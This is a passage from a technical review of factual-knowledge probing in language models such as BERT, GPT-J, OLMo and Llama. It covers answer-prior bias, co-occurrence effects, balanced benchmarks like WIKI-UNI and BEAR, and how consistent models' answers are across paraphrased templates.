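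| Method | BERT-large: hitting rate (%) | BERT-large: divergence | RoBERTa-large: hitting rate (%) | RoBERTa-large: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts, no training | 4.19 | 3.57 | 5.23 | 1.83 |
| P-tuning | 15.91 | 3.34 | 17.13 | 2.06 |
| Adapters | 12.77 | 5.54 | 16.88 | 3.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 13.11 | 8.07 | 12.23 | 6.11 |

All three kinds of training make the models much better at guessing without a subject. But the hitting rate depends on the test's answers as much as on the model's prior. Since "jazz" makes up over 70 percent of LAMA's answers on musical genre, a model that preferred "jazz" even slightly over every other answer would have a hitting rate above 70 percent on that relation. A model almost certain of an answer missing from the test would have a rate of zero.

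Cao and colleagues measured how well the prior fits the test by computing the KL divergence between the prior and LAMA's actual answers. It was 12.27 for the hand-written prompts, 10.40 for the mined ones and 10.27 for AutoPrompt, and accuracy was higher where the divergence was lower. For "work location", the divergence was 19.07 with "X used to work in ___" and 2.21 with "X was born in ___", which is the wrong template but scored much higher. A high hit rate after training therefore partly reflects that the model has learned which answers the test contains.

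The divergences in the table show how much a model's answers change when the subject is included, which the hitting rates don't measure. P-tuning and full fine-tuning both give BERT-large a high hitting rate, but the divergence is much larger after full fine-tuning (8.07 against 3.34). So a model can strongly favor certain answers without a subject and still rely heavily on the subject when it is present.

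Saynova and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL. Among the 1,209 correct answers described earlier, they flagged 355 as possible prompt bias because the answer was also among the model's top ten when a word like "he" or "it" replaced the subject. One was "Apple" as the creator of MacApp. Requiring only a place in the top ten is a lenient test, however. In a second check, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, ten times for each fact, and compared the answer's average probability with its probability in the normal query. The noise made the answer more likely for only 22 of the 1,209 facts, 18 of which had been flagged. For the other 337 flagged answers, hiding the subject in this way did not raise the answer's probability, and in most cases it probably lowered it. The 18 exceptions include queries such as "In X, the language spoken is a mixture of ___",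 which GPT-2 XL completes with "English" or "German".

This check covers only correct answers, so it can't show how often the prior leads to wrong ones. It suggests that the model may partly know an answer even when the template favours it.

One way to allow for this is to score how much difference the subject makes. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* introduces KaRR, a metric of how much specifying the subject and relation changes a model's chance of generating the object. The paper applies KaRR to 20 language models and reports that it agrees well with human evaluation.

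### What should stand in for the subject?

For BERT, replacing the subject with a mask token is reasonable in principle. BERT is trained to treat that token as an unknown word, so its ideal answer for the second blank in "___ was born in ___" is an average over all the words that could fill the first, weighted by how common they are there. This matches the formula for the prior given earlier.

Masking the subject with a single token causes two problems in practice. First, a single token in the subject's position will often be "he" or "she", while most subjects in LAMA are names of several tokens. Second, BERT was trained on long passages with about 15 percent of the tokens hidden, so it rarely had to complete a short, isolated sentence with both of its main words missing. Its probabilities for such input may be poor estimates.

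For a left-to-right model, "N/A" lacks even this justification, because it is just text that usually appears in forms and tables.

Xu and colleagues mention the masking token, "N/A" and an empty string as possible placeholders. They tested only the masking token on BERT and RoBERTa and only "N/A" on Llama 2, and they say that masking "may be suboptimal" for estimating the bias. None of the LAMA studies above compared placeholders on the same templates. The comparisons come from text classification, where a model labels a text, for example as positive or negative. Researchers estimate the model's bias toward particular labels by giving it a text without content, and then correct its answers for that bias.

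The choice of placeholder affects the results. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) reports that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, performed better overall when a single random English word replaced "N/A". The model still leaned slightly towards the positive label after a correction based on "N/A", but not after one based on the same number of random words. On one task, however, GPT-J kept predicting the label "hate" too often even with more random words in the placeholder. Drawing the words from texts of the same kind as the test fixed this.

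*Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that in a task where the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question, putting "N/A" in place of both texts pushed the model towards "yes", probably because identical texts look like a perfect match. A string of random words did not solve the problem either. A subject-masked query for BERT also has the same token in the subject and answer slots. That may be harmless for a model trained on masked text, but it is a reason to try other placeholders.

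Meaningless inputs may still differ a lot from each other inside the model. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) warns that this could make corrections unstable. Its method generates many such inputs and keeps the ones that BERT-large scores as the most natural lead-in to the answer. This selection improves its results.

Replacing the subject with an ordinary word such as "he" or "it" avoids strange inputs but introduces ambiguity. When Saynova and colleagues checked templates for the place where an organisation was formed, a query like "It was founded in ___" produced mostly years. Their check therefore did not flag the answer "London" for an invented band called Oasis of Prejudice, although the model can't have learned where a non-existent band was formed. A real name helps the model predict the right kind of answer, and any placeholder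 removes this help. Restricting the model to a list of candidates, as Xu and colleagues do, excludes the years but does not resolve every kind of ambiguity.

*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) estimates the prior without a placeholder, by running the model on many real queries and averaging the probabilities it gives. For a knowledge test, this would mean filling the template with every subject in turn. All the inputs would be normal sentences, and the average would follow the formula for the prior directly, with the test's subjects in place of those in the training text.

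But this average also depends on the facts the model has learned about those subjects. Suppose a model always completes the masked query with "London" but gives the correct birthplace for every person in a balanced test set. The average over real subjects would be perfectly even, while the masked query would show an extreme preference for London. The results differ because the masked query estimates the model's preference given the template alone, while the average estimates how often the model gives each answer in this particular test.

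The finding that priors are uneven probably holds despite these doubts, because a better placeholder is unlikely to turn a 90 percent preference for "Christian" into an even spread. The doubts matter more when dividing by the prior, which requires a much more accurate estimate of it, as the worked example showed.

### Where the preferences come from

With tuned prompts, some of the preference comes from the facts used to tune them. Wang and colleagues showed this by cutting each relation's two most common answers in those facts down to the frequency of the third, then fitting the P-tuning prompts again. The entropy of the top ten answers rose from 1.754 to 1.92, and accuracy fell slightly, from 49.4 to 48.8 percent. The entropy was still below the 2.077 of the hand-written prompts, perhaps because the remaining answers were not balanced either.

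Nobody tunes a hand-written prompt, so its bias toward certain answers must come mainly from the model's pre-training. Several counts from the training text could explain this bias. "London" is a common word overall. It is also common after "was born in", which is the count the answer prior ought to reflect. Finally, it is common in texts about particular people, some of whom were born there and some of whom were not. A model that picks "London" for this last reason is using information about the subject, even if it gets the fact wrong.

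Elazar and colleagues separated the effect of the template from the effect of the subject. They searched BERT's training text for the answers that occur with each template, whatever the subject, and for the answers that occur in the same sentence as each subject, whatever the template. As before, they estimated the effect of an answer being the most common rather than the second most common. For the subject counts, they also used templates that express a different relation, such as "X acquired Y" alongside "X worked for Y". If a model still gives the answer that occurs most often with the subject, it is not using the template. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points.

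| Model | Most common answer with the template | Most common answer with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 retrained versions of BERT-base, average | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT), four sizes | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 16.62 | 5.83 |

In BERT and ALBERT, the words that occur with the subject have more influence than the words that occur with the template. RoBERTa shows the reverse, although it learned from the same text in this experiment. Elazar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference may be due to an extra training task about pairs of sentences, which BERT and ALBERT have and RoBERTa lacks.

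As a control, they repeated the calculation on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, so the effects should have been zero. They were close to zero for the subject counts but ranged from −3.5 to 3.6 points for the template counts. The smallest ALBERT figure, 3.10, falls within that range and so is not evidence of an effect, while BERT's and RoBERTa's figures are clearly larger than the error. The earlier caveat about unmeasured factors applies here too.

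Both effects vary widely between relations, which the averages don't show. Across the 25 versions of BERT-base, the template effect was about 50 points for "member of" and for musical genre, but close to zero for citizenship. The subject effect was about 58 points for "capital of" and for a product's manufacturer, but only 2 points for place of birth. For "capital of", the template effect was only 0.41 points. So BERT relies on the template's usual answers in some relations and on words that usually appear with the subject in others, and a single figure for its bias doesn't mean very much.

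### Common words and common companions

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied left-to-right models with up to 6 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-J. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, so Kang and Choi could count the documents that mention both a subject and a possible answer. They then answered LAMA's questions without a model by choosing the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. This was right for about 60 percent of the facts, which is as accurate as GPT-J when it chooses from the same candidates. Like fastText, this method receives no information about the relation beyond the list of candidates.

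In 38 percent of GPT-J's mistakes, the model chose a word that appears with the subject in more documents than the right answer does. For example, it answered "London" for the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name appears with "London" in 246 documents and with "Detroit" in 19. For the owner of Bell Labs, it answered "Google" (5,167 shared documents) instead of "Nokia" (1,744).

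Kang and Choi call this co-occurrence bias and find that it is worst for rare facts. The share of such mistakes rose from zero, where the right answer appears in every document that mentions the subject, to 95 percent, where it appears in almost none. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because when the right answer appears in every document about the subject, no other word can appear in more, and when it appears in almost none, nearly any wrong answer will appear in more.

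Their examples also don't show which kind of frequency led to the mistakes. "London", "Tokyo", "France" and "Google" are common words that share many documents with almost any subject. GPT-J may have answered "London" because of an association with Tim Mitchell, or because it favours "London" for everyone. The mistakes on the rarest facts do suggest an association with the subject. In those, the word GPT-J chose appeared on average in 26 percent of the documents that mention the subject, which is a lot for a word with no particular connection to it. In the other 62 percent of its mistakes, the model did not choose a word that appears with the subject more often than the correct answer does, so something else must explain those. The answer prior is one candidate, but Kang and Choi did not measure it with subject-masked queries.

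Kang and Choi found that larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also did worse on facts whose subject and answer seldom appear together, although they had to use counts from the Pile as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data.

Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that this is a general weakness in how models learn. A model trained on a few texts that state a new fact tends to learn which words appear together rather than the fact that connects them. They also find that models represent these two kinds of knowledge differently.

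More recent evidence comes from OLMo, whose developers publish its training text in the order the model reads it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched about 2 trillion tokens of this text for some 10,000 subjects and answers. They wanted to know when a model comes to represent a relation linearly, meaning that one fixed calculation (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) turns its internal representation of any subject into that of the answer, such as "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". To test this, they used the calculation to edit a subject's representation and checked how often the model's answer changed as intended.

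This success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers appear together, at 0.66 with how often the subjects appear overall, and at 0.59 with how often the answers do. In OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version, simple representations had usually formed once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times, regardless of when in training the model reached that number. The 1-billion-parameter version needed about 4,000 joint appearances.

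So the joint frequency of subject and answer matters more here than the frequency of the answer alone, though these are correlations across 24 relations and the frequencies tend to rise and fall together. A high joint frequency is not always necessary for a correct answer. After seeing a few examples of the task, OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text.

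Merullo and colleagues also tried to use OLMo to estimate how common a correct answer is in its training text. When they used only the probability OLMo gives to the answer and its accuracy on the prompt, their estimates were hardly better than guessing the average. When they added measures of the linear representation, about 70 percent of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency. The weak estimates from probability and accuracy alone suggest that an answer's overall frequency has little influence on its probability once the prompt gives the model a subject and some examples.

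It does not show what happens without a subject, when frequency should matter most. The direct test would be to run subject-masked queries on a model like OLMo and compare the probability of each answer with how often that answer follows the same template in the training text. Elazar and colleagues come closest with their template counts, but they relate those counts to the model's answers about real subjects, not to its prior. The inference that uneven priors reflect the training text is therefore well supported, but how closely they follow it is still unclear.

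## Test sets with different answer distributions

A preference for "London" raises a model's score if many people in the test were born in London, and lowers it if few were. Researchers can therefore estimate how much such preferences affect a score by keeping the model and the templates fixed and changing how often each answer is correct. A model that knew the facts would give a different mix of answers on the new test, while one that mostly guessed from the template would give much the same mix as before. The guessing model's score would depend on how closely its mix matched that of the correct answers.

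Cao and colleagues ran this experiment in 2021 with their balanced test set, WIKI-UNI, which covers the same 41 relations as LAMA.

### WIKI-UNI and LAMA-UHN

To build WIKI-UNI, Cao and colleagues sampled 50,000 Wikidata facts with single-token objects for each relation, removed those whose object was not in the model's vocabulary, and counted the facts for each remaining answer. They dropped every answer with fewer facts than the median count and kept a random sample of that many facts for each of the others. For example, if five cities have 400, 90, 20, 6 and 2 facts, the median is 20, so the first three keep 20 facts each and the other two are dropped. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

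WIKI-UNI's answers are balanced only within each relation. In *BEAR*, which introduces a later balanced test of the same name, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) point out that seven relations supply more than half of WIKI-UNI's facts. Averaging the per-relation scores stops those seven from dominating, but it also gives relations with few facts as much weight as the others, even though their scores are less reliable.

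LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is LAMA without the facts that are easy to guess from the subject's name, such as those where the name contains the answer, as "Apple Watch" does. Its answers are still unbalanced. According to Zhong and colleagues, always giving a relation's most common answer scores 23.8 percent on LAMA-UHN, slightly more than the 22.0 percent on LAMA. BERT-base with the hand-written templates drops from 31.1 percent on LAMA to 21.8 percent on LAMA-UHN, below that baseline. LAMA-UHN therefore measures how much models gain from revealing names, but not how much they gain from favouring common answers.

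### BERT's answers on LAMA and WIKI-UNI

The table shows what percentage of cases the most common answers account for, averaged over relations. The first two rows count correct answers, and the last two count the answers BERT-large gave with the hand-written templates.

| | Most common answer | Three most common | Five most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, LAMA | 22.04 | 39.37 | 48.03 |
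| Correct answers, WIKI-UNI | 1.68 | 5.03 | 7.78 |
| BERT-large's answers, LAMA | 31.09 | 49.21 | 57.93 |
| BERT-large's answers, WIKI-UNI | 27.12 | 44.19 | 52.18 |

The two sets have very different distributions of correct answers, but BERT-large's answers hardly change. The correlation between its answers on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI was above 0.8 in more than half of the relations, whether the templates were hand-written, mined or generated by AutoPrompt. Its precision with the hand-written templates fell from 30.36 on LAMA to 16.47 on WIKI-UNI. The results for RoBERTa-large were similar. Its precision fell from 23.65 to 13.59, and its five most common answers made up 63.58 percent of its predictions on WIKI-UNI.

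On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large gives one of its five most common answers in 52.18 percent of cases. No five answers are correct for more than 7.78 percent of the facts on average, so at least 44.4 percent of the model's predictions must be wrong answers from these five.

These figures show that the model's errors are concentrated on a few answers, but not why. The same pattern would appear if the model made sensible guesses about unfamiliar people or if a preference for those answers overrode facts it had learned.

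### Do higher-scoring templates only fit the test?

Cao and colleagues argue that "better" prompts merely fit the test. As evidence, they report the KL divergence between a template's answer prior and the distribution of correct answers in LAMA, where a lower value means a closer fit. The table shows this divergence alongside precision for BERT-large.

| Relation | Template | Precision | KL divergence |
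|---|---|---|---|
| All | Hand-written | 30.36 | 12.27 |
| All | Mined | 39.49 | 10.40 |
| All | AutoPrompt | 40.36 | 10.27 |
| Citizenship | X is ___ citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | X returned to ___ | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Work location | X used to work in ___ | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| Work location | X was born in ___ | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Instance of | X is a ___ | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Instance of | X is a small ___ | 52.60 | 13.98 |

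The individual examples are more persuasive than the three averages. "Returned to" scores well on a relation it doesn't express, as "was born in" does on work location, so clearer wording can't explain its success.

But a lower divergence can also reflect a real improvement. The model could answer with any word, and "X is ___ citizen" makes an adjective likely. Zhong and colleagues give the example of Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, for whom BERT-base answers "Danish" when the correct answer is the name of a country. The template scores zero on citizenship however much the model knows, and its divergence is large because its prior gives country names very little probability. A template that made clear that a country belongs in the blank would improve both the score and the divergence without favouring any particular country.

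Xu and colleagues used typed querying, which removes this problem. For each template, they found the candidate that BERT-base ranks first when the query has no subject, and calculated how often that answer is correct. The table compares this accuracy with the ordinary score.

| Prompt | Favourite answer, LAMA | Favourite answer, WIKI-UNI | Ordinary score, LAMA | Ordinary score, WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
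| Hand-written | 5.23 | 1.05 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| LPAQA | 6.36 | 1.70 | 38.1 | 19.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52 | 1.71 | 43.9 | 20.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47 | 1.72 | 49.4 | 23.1 |

On LAMA, the answers that OptiPrompt prompts favour are correct about three times as often as those that hand-written templates favour. They are correct even more often on LAMA-UHN, at 17.55 percent, because removing revealing names does not make the answers any more balanced. On WIKI-UNI, the favoured answers are correct less than 2 percent of the time for every prompt.

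The ordinary scores support Cao and colleagues' argument most strongly. OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written templates shrinks from 12.3 points on LAMA to 3.1 on WIKI-UNI, and AutoPrompt's shrinks from 6.8 to 0.6. Most of these prompts' gains on LAMA therefore depend on LAMA's mix of facts.

Xu and colleagues go further and say that OptiPrompt's bias inflates its LAMA score by over 16.47 points. Their test doesn't measure this inflation, because the model may know some of the facts whose answer is also the one it favours most, and a bias toward its second or third most favoured answer can also raise the score.

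They also use "overfitting" for all four kinds of prompt, although it suits only those that someone selected or tuned on similar facts. Nobody fitted the hand-written templates to LAMA's answers, and they fit rather badly. The answers they favour are right 5.23 percent of the time, while always giving the most common correct answer scores 22.0 percent.

### Prompts for a network that knows nothing

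As another check on the tuned prompts, Zhong and colleagues fitted prompts to models with random weights, where any success must come from the facts used for fitting. OptiPrompt got 19.9 percent of LAMA's facts right using BERT-base with random weights, compared with 50.8 percent using the trained model. Almost all of the random model's correct answers were the most common answer in the training facts. Random-weight versions of BERT-large (19.3 percent), RoBERTa-large (19.6) and ALBERT (16.9) gave similar results.

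AutoPrompt scored zero with random weights, but this may be because a prompt made of real tokens is harder to fit to a random network. With the trained BERT-base, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produce the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of these prompts gives "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test.

Even a small wording change can have a similar effect. BERT-base answers "bishop" 9.5 percent of the time with the hand-written template "X has the position of ___". The LPAQA version, "X has the position of a ___", raises this to 50.9 percent, although "bishop" is correct for only 27.3 percent of the people.

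Next, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if it could be predicted by their word-counting classifier or by a BERT model that they had trained on the training facts after randomising its weights or just its word vectors. The trained BERT-base scored as follows:

| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 |
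| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. This matches the result on WIKI-UNI, where its lead almost vanishes. OptiPrompt still leads by 8.7 points on the hard facts, so it probably helps the model recall some facts. But Zhong and colleagues warn that subtler patterns in the training facts might predict some of the hard facts too.

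### Are WIKI-UNI's facts harder?

WIKI-UNI differs from LAMA in the source of its facts as well as the balance of its answers. LAMA takes its facts from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata facts to sentences in Wikipedia, while WIKI-UNI takes them directly from Wikidata, including obscure entries. Balancing removes most of the facts with popular answers, so less common answers make up a larger share, although the median rule excludes the rarest. Cao and colleagues did not match the two sets for how often their facts appear in text.

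Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and tested them on BEAR. For each fact, they counted the training sentences that mention both the subject and the answer. The models got 79 to 89 percent of facts right when there were at least 1,024 of these sentences, and 26 to 33 percent when there were fewer. Some of this gap may come from the answer prior, since facts that appear so often probably tend to have common answers. Still, the gap is large enough that a modest difference in how rare the facts are could produce much of the drop on WIKI-UNI.

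Something besides favourite answers also seems to affect Xu and colleagues' results. The hand-written templates score 17.1 points lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA, but their favourite-answer accuracy is only about 4 points lower. Subtracting the drop in favourite-answer accuracy from the drop in the ordinary score leaves 11 to 14 points for each of the four kinds of prompt. This calculation is crude because it ignores lower-ranked preferences and facts the model really knows, but similar remainders are what one would expect if WIKI-UNI's facts were harder.

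The fall from 30.36 to 16.47 therefore does not measure how far LAMA overstates BERT's knowledge. Two other findings are safer: the tuned prompts lose most of their advantage, which harder facts alone would not obviously cause, and BERT's answers stay concentrated on a few words even when the correct answers are spread out.

### BEAR

Wiland and colleagues balanced the answers in BEAR and tried to avoid obscure facts. They noticed that 72 percent of LAMA's answers for the relation "continent" are "Antarctica", because random sampling from Wikidata picks up many small islands there. For BEAR, they excluded people, places and other entries whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. They also removed relations that allow several correct answers, such as the neighbours of a country, and subjects whose names reveal the answer.

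BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. In 46 of the relations, there are 5 to 25 possible answers, and each is correct for several subjects. In the other 14, such as the capitals of countries, there are 60 possible answers, and each is correct for only one subject. A larger version has 40,916 facts. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 facts from the larger version and 100 from LAMA, and could confirm 96 from the larger version and 97 from LAMA. But 35 percent of the LAMA questions had more than one correct answer, compared with 11 percent for BEAR.

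BEAR has no blank to fill. The tester writes out a full sentence for every possible answer and chooses the sentence to which the model gives the highest probability. For the capital of Uganda, the log probabilities in Wiland and colleagues' illustration are:

- The capital of Uganda is Kampala: −6.2
- The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan: −7.1
- The capital of Uganda is Thimphu: −8.4
- The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires: −9.8

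Scoring the whole sentence allows answers of any length, anywhere in the sentence. For a left-to-right model, the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. For a masked model, the tester scores each token in turn by hiding it and any later tokens of the same word, then adds up the scored tokens' log probabilities. This sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood because it is not the logarithm of a real probability for the sentence.

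Ranking full sentences does not remove the answer prior. A left-to-right model's probability for the sentence equals P(o|s,t) multiplied by the probability of the subject and template, which is the same for every answer. The ranking therefore follows P(o|s,t), and a popular answer keeps its advantage. BEAR only ensures that favoring popular answers does not raise a model's overall score. On a balanced test, the label-shift rule would divide by the prior, which BEAR's ranking does not do, so a model with strong preferences for certain answers may score lower on BEAR than its knowledge would allow.

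Masked models are a partial exception. Their sum also includes the probability of the subject given the answer. If the subject and the answer were single tokens and the model's probabilities were coherent, Bayes' rule would give:

- log P(o|s,t) + log P(s|o,t) = 2 log P(o|s,t) − log P(o|t) + a constant

If we ignore the template's tokens, this ranks answers by P(o|s,t) divided by the square root of the prior, which is half of the full correction on a logarithmic scale. The effect is weaker for most names because they have several tokens, and each token helps to predict the others. It may still be one reason why Wiland and colleagues got lower accuracy when they counted only the answer's tokens.

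They also compared BEAR with LAMA on the relations the two share, using the same templates and scoring. Models did worse on BEAR. BERT-base, for example, did very well on LAMA's questions about manufacturers but much worse on BEAR's. BEAR's subjects are better known than LAMA's, so obscure facts can't easily explain this drop, though they might explain the one on WIKI-UNI. But BEAR removes revealing names as well as balancing the answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

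### Newer models on BEAR

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) added two templates per relation and tested newer models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the templates. Random guessing scores 4.7%.

| Model | Wiland and colleagues, three templates | Kissling and colleagues, five templates |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.4 | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 21.5 | 21.1 |
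| ModernBERT-large | – | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 66.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | – | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | – | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | – | 51.0 |

Within a model family, larger models score higher, but newer ones don't always. Gemma 3, for example, scores lower than the smaller, older Gemma. Kissling and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. This tuning may change the probability a model assigns to a plain sentence, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it knows less. All the models tested are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

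The training text also affects the score. The original GPT-2 medium, trained on web pages, scored 19.0 percent. A GPT-2 model of the same size that Christoph and colleagues trained on Wikipedia alone scored 30.4 percent. Wiland and colleagues acknowledge that BEAR probably favours models trained on Wikipedia, as LAMA does.

Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the best model in the table, still gives some odd answers. It scores "iOS is developed by Google" above the same sentence with Apple, though only by 0.42 to 0.34 when the scores are converted to probabilities over the candidates. It also gives Turkey as the place of death of Kazım Ayvaz, a Turkish wrestler who died in Sweden, an answer that Wiland and colleagues regard as an educated guess.

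Kissling and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its chosen answer with how often that answer was right. The average gap was 45 percentage points for BERT-base, 19 for Gemma 3 and 11 for Qwen3.5, mostly because the probabilities were too high. When they averaged the probability over the five templates, counting zero for each template that gave a different answer, the gap shrank to 22, 5 and 3 points. Such errors would also distort the results of dividing BEAR's scores by a prior.

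### Correct answers without supporting text

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, counted a BEAR fact as correct only if the model got it right with all three templates. GPT-2 medium scored 10.1 percent under this rule, about half its average over single templates. Balancing the answers therefore does not make a model consistent across wordings.

They also trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia and tested it on the 3,221 BEAR facts whose subject and answer appear together at least ten times in that text. It got 20.5 percent right. For each fact it got right, they removed every sentence they could find that mentions both the subject and the answer. They also removed sentences that mention just one of the two, unless that name was very common. A second model trained on the remaining text still scored 17.3 percent. These figures imply that the first model got about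 660 facts right, and that the second got 261 of those wrong and about 400 right.

The filter may have missed sentences that use other names for the same things. Sindlinger and colleagues also mention answer priors and transfer from related facts, two explanations that Christoph and colleagues had proposed for a similar result. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their models' answers still gives a fact with no matching sentence about a 12 percent chance of a correct answer.

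On the full BEAR dataset, an answer prior alone can't raise a score above chance, because always giving the same answer is right no more often than guessing at random. To beat chance, the model would need some clue from the subject, such as an Italian-sounding name. But the 3,221 facts chosen by frequency may no longer be balanced. They probably include more of the common answers, so a preference for those answers could raise the score again.

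Filtering also led the second model to get some facts right that the first had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to competition between answers. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training text, the model no longer ranks "Warsaw" above "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. If they are right, the first model had learned something about Prague, but its bias toward Warsaw concealed it.

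## Experiments with paraphrased templates

WIKI-UNI and BEAR change which answers are correct and keep the wording fixed, while other experiments test one model on the same fact with several differently worded templates. Any difference in the answers then comes from the wording. This is a fault in the model only if the templates ask for the same thing, and paraphrases don't always do that.

### Counting agreement

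*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) compares a model's answers in pairs. With n templates, each fact has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and consistency is the share of pairs whose answers match. The table shows BERT-large's answers for four subjects, with three templates each.

| Subject and relation | Correct answer | BERT-large's answers | Matching pairs |
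|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, capital | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| Nissan Livina Geniss, maker | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| iCloud, developer | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger, developer | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |

Seven of the twelve pairs match, so consistency is 58 percent. The answers for Yahoo! Messenger count as perfectly consistent even though they are all wrong. A program that always gave the most common object of each relation would have a consistency of 100 percent but an accuracy of only 23.1 percent. Object likelihood bias can therefore raise consistency, because a model strongly biased toward "Microsoft" with every template will repeat that answer. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues also report how many facts a model gets right with all the templates. In this table, it is one in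 four.

Counting pairs also makes disagreement look larger than it is. If seven of nine templates produce one answer and the other two produce another, only 22 of the 36 pairs match, so consistency is 61 percent even though 78 percent of the templates produce the same answer.

### Three sets of paraphrases

| Set | Relations | Templates | Average per relation | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 38 | 328 | 8.6 | Experts |
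| ParaTrex | 40 | 1,526 | 38.2 | GPT-3.5, with human checks |
| MyriadLAMA | 41 | 4,100 | 100 | A researcher and GPT-4, with human checks |

Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel from LAMA's templates. They added the correct paraphrases from LPAQA, patterns from Wikipedia sentences that mention a known subject and object, and wordings of their own. Graduate students who judged 156 of the paraphrases agreed with the experts on 95.5 percent of them. (Yang and colleagues count 329 templates in 39 relations.)

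Yang and colleagues found ParaRel too small and its wordings too similar, so they made ParaTrex to test how well their own trained models handle unfamiliar prompts. They gave GPT-3.5 each LAMA template with Wikidata's description of the relation and asked for 40 paraphrases, some very short and some long. People then removed the ambiguous and repetitive ones. Eleven judges accepted 92 percent of a sample of the paraphrases.

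Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba made MyriadLAMA for *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* They wrote five templates per relation by hand and had GPT-4 reword each one 19 times. They also varied the subjects' names using aliases from Wikidata. Together, the templates and aliases gave about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

### How consistent the models are

Elazar and colleagues used typed querying and left out relations with several correct answers, such as the neighbours of a country. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues later removed more problematic facts in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, such as the maker of the SNES-CD, which the data lists as both Sony and Nintendo. They used this cleaned version of ParaRel to test larger models, including Atlas, which looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers. All figures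 in the table are percentages.

| Model | Version | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Original | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | Original | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| BERT-large | Cleaned | 48 | 60 | 29 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Cleaned | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | Cleaned | 75 | 71 | 43 |
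| Atlas, 880 million | Cleaned | 81 | 77 | 47 |

BERT-large gets 48.1 percent of the facts right with LAMA's template, but only 29.5 percent right across all templates. It therefore fails on at least one paraphrase for about four in ten of the facts it gets right with LAMA's template. Its consistency varies widely by relation, with 92 percent for capitals and 44 percent for owners. Making LLaMA nine times larger raises its consistency by only four points.

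Models are more consistent about facts they seem to know. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2 percent for facts it got right with at least one template and 48.1 percent for the rest. But a less accurate model can be more consistent. Elazar and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained on one million tokens had an accuracy of 11.2 percent and a consistency of 37.1 percent, while one trained on 100 million tokens had an accuracy of 22.1 percent and a consistency of 31.5 percent. They point out that the first model also had far fewer parameters. A strong preference for a few answers would produce the same pattern, but they did not measure the models' answer priors.

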